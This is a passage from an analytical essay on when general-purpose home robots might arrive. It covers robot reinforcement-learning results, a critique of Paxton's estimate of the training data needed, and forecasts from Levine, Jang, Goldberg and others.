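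*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) also began with imitation. It then improved each policy using recordings of the policy's own attempts, and finished with a short period of live practice. Across eight tasks, the robots succeeded in all 1,000 trials. The table shows the stronger of the two imitation baselines, which averaged 67.8%, and combines the trials of two versions of the final policy.

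| Task in RL-100 | Imitation alone | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 32 of 50 | 100 of 100 |
| Tabletop bowling | 40 of 50 | 100 of 100 |
| Pouring | 24 of 50 | 100 of 100 |
| Folding a towel | 34 of 50 | 300 of 300 |
| Unscrewing | 35 of 50 | 100 of 100 |
| Orange juicing, placing | 44 of 50 | 150 of 150 |
| Orange juicing, removal | 38 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
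| Folding a box | 24 of 50 | 100 of 100 |

The juicing robot also served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure.

These results are impressive, but even a robot with a perfect score can fail later. A robot with a true success rate of 97% would pass 100 trials in a row about 5% of the time, and at 97% per step it would finish a 20-step chore only 54% of the time. Changing conditions are a bigger concern. When Lei and colleagues altered surfaces, materials or shapes without retraining, average success fell to 90%. When they gave the pouring robot a different container, it succeeded only 60% of the time even after extra training. Homes are full of different containers, so Javed's objection still applies.

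Newer systems use reinforcement learning outside the lab. In π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a two-armed robot practiced making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. Practice roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks, and the final success rate was above 90% on everything except the most varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. Making an espresso takes about seven steps, so a 90% success rate for the whole job implies about 98.5% per step. π0.7 later performed about as well on the same tasks with one general model, which matters because a household can't train a separate model for every chore.

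The 20-step calculation also treats every mistake as final. If a robot notices a failed grasp and tries again, two attempts at 90% give a 99% chance of success, and the chance of finishing the chore rises from 12% to 82%. Learning to recover may therefore help as much as learning to avoid mistakes, although some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be fixed by trying again.

Paxton is less convincing in suggesting that reinforcement learning avoids the problem with touch. A robot practicing alone can use its own tactile sensors whether or not a person feels anything. But HiL-SERL relies on human corrections, and when Luo and colleagues left them out, success fell to 48% on the memory card and to zero on a car dashboard. *HiFun* (2026) found that people who teleoperated an arm and a dexterous hand together could not consistently give reliable corrections on tasks with a lot of contact,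 where touch should help most.

### How good a robot's hands need to be

Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer at Agility, thinks Brooks makes many good points but sets too high a standard. He told the Deccan Herald that general-purpose robots don't need human-level dexterity to be valuable. Velagapudi has a commercial interest in this view, but the results from Physical Intelligence support him, since a two-finger gripper that makes coffee and folds shirts is already useful to some people.

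Brooks allows that the dexterity of deployed robots may improve markedly by 2036 and still be pathetic compared with a human hand. He and Paxton could then both be right if robots can handle most of the dishes but still can't light a match. But Velagapudi's argument also makes the human shape harder to justify, since companies defend it by saying a humanoid could do any job a person can. Physical Intelligence got its results with fixed arms and robots on wheels, and a household that only wants those chores done has little reason to pay for legs unless it has stairs.

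## How much data a general robot needs, and when it could arrive

The robots that fold shirts and make espresso were trained on those particular chores. A general-purpose robot would need data from many more. In the 2025 post on a "robot GPT", Paxton estimated how long a company would take to collect that data, with a target of 2 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used to train the language model Llama 2.

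### The estimate step by step

Paxton assumes a robot that records ten camera frames a second. An image yields hundreds of tokens, but Paxton counts only one per frame as useful because consecutive frames look much alike. At ten tokens a second, collecting 2 trillion tokens takes 200 billion seconds, or about 6,340 years. (The figure in Paxton's post is 6,377, a negligible error.) No robot can work around the clock and learn something every second, so Paxton multiplies by ten and rounds up to 70,000 robot-years.

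A fleet of 1,000 robots would cut that to 70 years. If each robot-year comes with ten years of simulated experience, the 70 years become 7. Adding ten years of human video for each robot-year cuts the total to 0.7 years, or a little over eight months. Paxton guesses that running such a fleet for a year would cost about a billion dollars, or a million dollars per robot, and names Figure and Tesla as companies that might be able to afford it.

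Physical Intelligence trained π0 on 10,000 hours of robot data. If every second was useful, that is 360 million tokens as Paxton counts them, or 0.018% of the target.

### Do the sources multiply?

Dividing by ten twice counts one robot-year, together with its simulation and video, as 100 robot-years. But the company would have only 21 years of experience: one real, ten simulated and ten on video. If the sources are added rather than multiplied, 1,000 robots would need 3.3 years to collect enough data, which would cost over $3 billion at the same rate.

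| How the sources combine | Time for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|
| Only real robot data counts | 70 years |
| Simulation and video add to it (1 + 10 + 10) | 3.3 years |
| They multiply each other (10 × 10) | 0.7 years |
| They multiply, with 100 simulated years per real one (100 × 10) | 26 days |

Paxton considered the ratio of 100 in the last row, then cut it to ten. It comes from a 2025 paper in which Maddukuri and colleagues, at NVIDIA and elsewhere, used 10 real demonstrations of a task to generate 1,000 simulated ones. Paxton's figure for video also comes from the mix of data in one research project. From such a mix we can see how much of each kind of data the researchers used, but not how many real demonstrations the other data could replace. The multiplication must also be wrong somewhere, since it can give an estimate of 26 days for a general-purpose robot.

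Paxton's estimate assumes that the data sources "stack" because robots learn different things from simulation and human video, and Paxton concedes that this may be false. If the hard part of robotics is the contact between a gripper and the world, a company may need far more robot data. Paxton also warns that the tokens have to come from a wide variety of tasks, which is "actually very hard to get". Paxton therefore concludes only that a company with enough robots, operators and computers could reach the target "in just a few years", a looser estimate than 0.7 years.

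There is some evidence that one source of data can make another more productive. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot learned to hammer a nail. It needed 50 hours of training with carefully designed rewards alone, but only about six when it also had 25 human demonstrations. The demonstrations added very little data, but they made the practice about eight times as productive.

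The value of human video seems to depend on how much robot data a company already has. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues tested robots in situations that appeared only in the human video. Adding that video helped only once the model had trained on a large and diverse enough set of robot data. So Paxton's factor of ten for video can't be a constant. It may be close to one for a startup with few robots, in which case cheap video wouldn't let the startup skip the expensive work of collecting robot data.

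### Can other data replace robot experience?

Ken Goldberg reaches a similar number to Paxton's but is much more pessimistic. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he describes a "100,000-year data gap", the time a person would need to read all the text used to train a large language model. This is close to Paxton's 70,000 robot-years mostly by chance, since Goldberg based his number on reading speed and Paxton counted camera frames. Goldberg thinks robots will need more than 100,000 years of data because physical skill is more complex than language.

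He also rejects video and simulation as shortcuts to getting enough data. Video doesn't record the exact motions of a hand, and recovering them in three dimensions from a flat picture is very hard. Simulation works for running and backflips, but he thinks it doesn't work for useful tasks done with the hands. That leaves teleoperation, where eight hours of work produces eight hours of data.

Most of the experts who spoke to Understanding AI shared his doubts about simulation. The Allen Institute for AI has made one of the more serious attempts to train robots in simulation, using 5,704 hours of simulated movement in 94,200 environments. The resulting model could control a real robot well enough to put an apple on a plate. But the researchers did not attempt cloth, food or tight insertions, which are involved in much of what people do in a kitchen or laundry room.

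Sergey Levine, a cofounder of Physical Intelligence, argues in the essay *Sporks of AGI* that nothing fully replaces real robot experience. Levine treats simulation, human video and recordings from handheld grippers as substitutes. Each helps only where it matches the conditions the robot will face. A more capable model gets better at telling the substitute from the real thing, so less of what it learns carries over to the robot. Engineers can hide the differences from the model, but doing so also hides information it needs. Of the many readers who told Levine the answer was obvious, about half thought the argument was right and half thought it was wrong.

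Eric Jang used to agree that home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. In *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, Jang (2026) now says that developers can teach a robot general skills using broad data from sources quite unlike it, then add a small amount of data from the robot itself. In 2023 the broad data came from other robots, by 2025 from handheld grippers, and in 2026 from first-person video of people. A reader asked Paxton whether every type of robot would need its own 2 trillion tokens. If Jang is right, companies can reuse most of the data across machines.

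Jang gives the sizes of the datasets that companies use in 2026 to the nearest power of ten. The last column compares them with the 55.6 million hours that 2 trillion tokens represent before Paxton's tenfold allowance for wasted time.

| Type of data | Hours in 2026, according to Jang | Share of 55.6 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| First-person video of people | 1 to 9 million | 2% to 16% |
| Handheld grippers | 100,000 to 900,000 | 0.2% to 1.6% |
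| Teleoperated robots | 10,000 to 90,000 | 0.02% to 0.16% |

Figure is now adding to the first row quickly. *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (Koetsier, 2026) reported in November that the company had 37.5 million videos and that 210,000 people a week were uploading more, adding 81 minutes of footage every second. That comes to just under four hours a week per person, which seems plausible. At that rate, Figure would collect 2 trillion of Paxton's tokens in about 1.3 years, or in 14 years with the tenfold allowance. But all of it would be human video, so by Levine's argument Figure could reach the target and still lack the data its robots most need.

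Figure ran the best test of that argument so far. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the company tried its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes, on chores such as tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. The robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model trained without the human data. Figure reported its own results, but a gap that wide is hard to dismiss. It strongly supports Jang on the value of human video. It doesn't refute Levine, who accepts surrogates as a supplement, and 56% is well short of what a household would want.

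### Why deploying more robots may not be enough

Paxton thinks teleoperation alone won't fill the gap. In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, apparently from mid-2025, Paxton predicts that developers will eventually run out of teleoperation data and that robots will have to learn from their own practice. The same post describes a "pretty dramatic shift" in Paxton's thinking, away from planning and hand-designed modules and towards learning from data, but Paxton adds that having people collect the data will always have limits. Even an ambitious teleoperation project is much smaller than the estimate assumes. The startup Tutor Intelligence, which Paxton and Jiafei Duan interviewed on RoboPapers in 2026, has 100 robots in its "data factory", a tenth of the fleet Paxton assumed.

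Another option is to sell robots and learn from what they do, but most of them do the same thing all day. In the post on deployment data, Paxton illustrates how much they miss by counting the possible arrangements of a scene. Describing the pose of a two-armed robot on a mobile base takes 18 numbers, with four for the base and torso, six for each hand and one for each gripper. Each loose object adds six more. If every number can take just ten values, a scene with one object has 10²⁴ possible arrangements, and a scene with ten objects has 10⁷⁸, close to the number of atoms in the known universe. Most of these arrangements don't matter for any chore, but a robot that moves the same bin between the same two shelves will see almost none of the ones that do.

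Improving a robot gets harder as it succeeds more often, because it produces fewer failures to learn from. Xiaomi took about four months to raise a robot's success rate at inserting a nut from 90.2% to 98%. Collecting 100 failures would take about 1,000 attempts at the starting rate and 5,000 at 98%.

Training data was easier to collect for self-driving cars than it is for humanoid robots. A car is useful with a person at the wheel, so Tesla could sell cars and record the driving long before any of them drove itself, though Paxton notes that the data alone did not produce a working robotaxi. A humanoid that needs a person to control it for every chore doesn't save any labor. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics startup Skild, described this to Understanding AI as a "chicken-and-egg problem" in which robots must do useful work to gather good data but need good data to do useful work.

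Homes are Paxton's main exception, because robots keep encountering new situations there. Paxton thinks companies with remote operators, such as 1X and Weave Robotics, will be able to solve the data problem in homes, but calls this on-demand help an "excruciating" way to collect data. It could also be expensive. If 1X paid its operators $15 an hour, the $499 monthly rent for its NEO robot would cover about 33 hours of their time, with nothing left to cover the cost of the robot itself.

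### What Paxton predicted

In the late-2025 post about NEO, Paxton was "very optimistic about useful home robots arriving in the next couple of years". If "a couple" means two, that would be by around the end of 2027. Paxton gave no probability and added that a lot of work remained.

The prediction depends a lot on what counts as useful. Paxton opens the post by imagining robots that load the dishes and fold the laundry, but warns that the first NEOs may disappoint buyers who want that. A fair test might be whether ordinary households keep paying for a robot because it does those two chores, with a person stepping in only occasionally. Requiring it to do any chore in any house would go far beyond what Paxton promised.

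People also disagree about how reliable a general robot must be. Paxton later wrote that most real-world work requires success rates of 97% to 99.9%. Kyle Vogt, who used to run the self-driving company Cruise and now runs The Bot Company, thinks 90% to 99% is enough in homes, according to Sacra's *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*. He reasons that a failure there leaves a toy on the floor rather than causing a death. If a household gives its robot ten jobs a day, it will see an average of one failure a day at 90%, one every ten days at 99%, and one every hundred days at 99.9%. Daily failures are tolerable if the job is picking up toys, but not if it is carrying wine glasses. Vogt's standard therefore suits a robot with one low-risk task better than it suits a general-purpose robot.

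Paxton thinks smaller, simpler policies can handle tightly constrained industrial tasks, so a company can sell a warehouse robot without collecting anywhere near 2 trillion tokens. Good warehouse sales would therefore do little to confirm the forecast about homes.

Paxton does not appear to have posted a new date since. The closest is the end of the deployment post, online by July 2026, where Paxton expects growing numbers of robots to generate the data for general-purpose machines but says "it might take a while to get there". That sounds more cautious than the NEO post, but it isn't a retraction, since a robot can be useful at home well before it is general-purpose.

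### Other researchers' dates

Jang's forecast is the closest to Paxton's. In April 2026, Jang predicted that the first two or three general-purpose home robots would go on sale in October 2027, which fits Paxton's schedule, and that a dozen or more companies would follow soon after. But Jang expects these first products to be "interesting-but-not-very-useful", doing some tidying, some laundry and a few party tricks for a few thousand enthusiasts, with useful robots coming later.

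Levine's median estimate for robots that can run a household entirely on their own is 2030, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025). Although the date is later than Paxton's, the prediction is bolder because it describes a far more capable robot. Levine prefers to watch for when robots become useful enough to deploy and start improving from their own experience. He told Patel, the podcast's host, that this "could be very soon".

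Goldberg said in September 2025 that the breakthrough in humanoids would not come in two years, five years or even ten. Brooks similarly expects their dexterity to remain poor beyond 2036. After interviews with many roboticists, Understanding AI (2026) predicts that solving all the problems of putting humanoids to work will take "many years — maybe even decades." In one of its examples, Physical Intelligence used 176 successful demonstrations, about eight hours of data, to train a robot for a single chore, turning a sock inside out. Across a set of such household challenges, the company's robots succeeded 52% of the time and were usually four to ten times slower than a person.

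That September article also reports that Generalist announced a model in August that could learn a new task from one human demonstration, and that Skild soon announced one that could learn tasks of up to ten minutes from a single video. If this works in ordinary homes, Paxton's plan of teaching each robot on site will take much less work.

### Where things stood in December 2026

A little over a year into Paxton's two-year timeline, most humanoids were not doing useful work. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimated that companies installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 but that only a few thousand were actually working. Customers had bought most of the others for entertainment. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), which reports that estimate, also shows that even warehouses are adopting humanoids slowly. Agility, Paxton's employer,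 went public in November after reporting $174,362 in revenue and no robot sales for the first half of the year. It has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, but the buyer is a related party and the robots are due to ship in 2027.

Tesla is behind schedule with Optimus. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reported that the robot was moving into production in October. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Elon Musk now hopes to deliver it to customers in late 2027 and blames the delay on the hands, durability and AI. *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026) noted that Musk repeated the date in December without saying how many robots Tesla would build. Even if Tesla keeps to this schedule, Optimus will not reach customers until the end of Paxton's two years.

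Figure has made more visible progress. By November it had built its 1,000th Figure 03, so a fleet of the size in Paxton's estimate now exists. But Figure has not shown that those robots are collecting the varied data the estimate requires. Adcock calls the company's newest model "baby AGI" and, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), promises robots that can work for hours in homes they have never seen. The 56% result from September is better evidence of what the robots can do than that promise.

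1X planned to put NEO into homes by the end of 2026. In late October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, described the robot as on sale but still controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. It is unclear whether any paying customer has received one. The company has told the *Wall Street Journal* that families with young children can't join this year's testing program.
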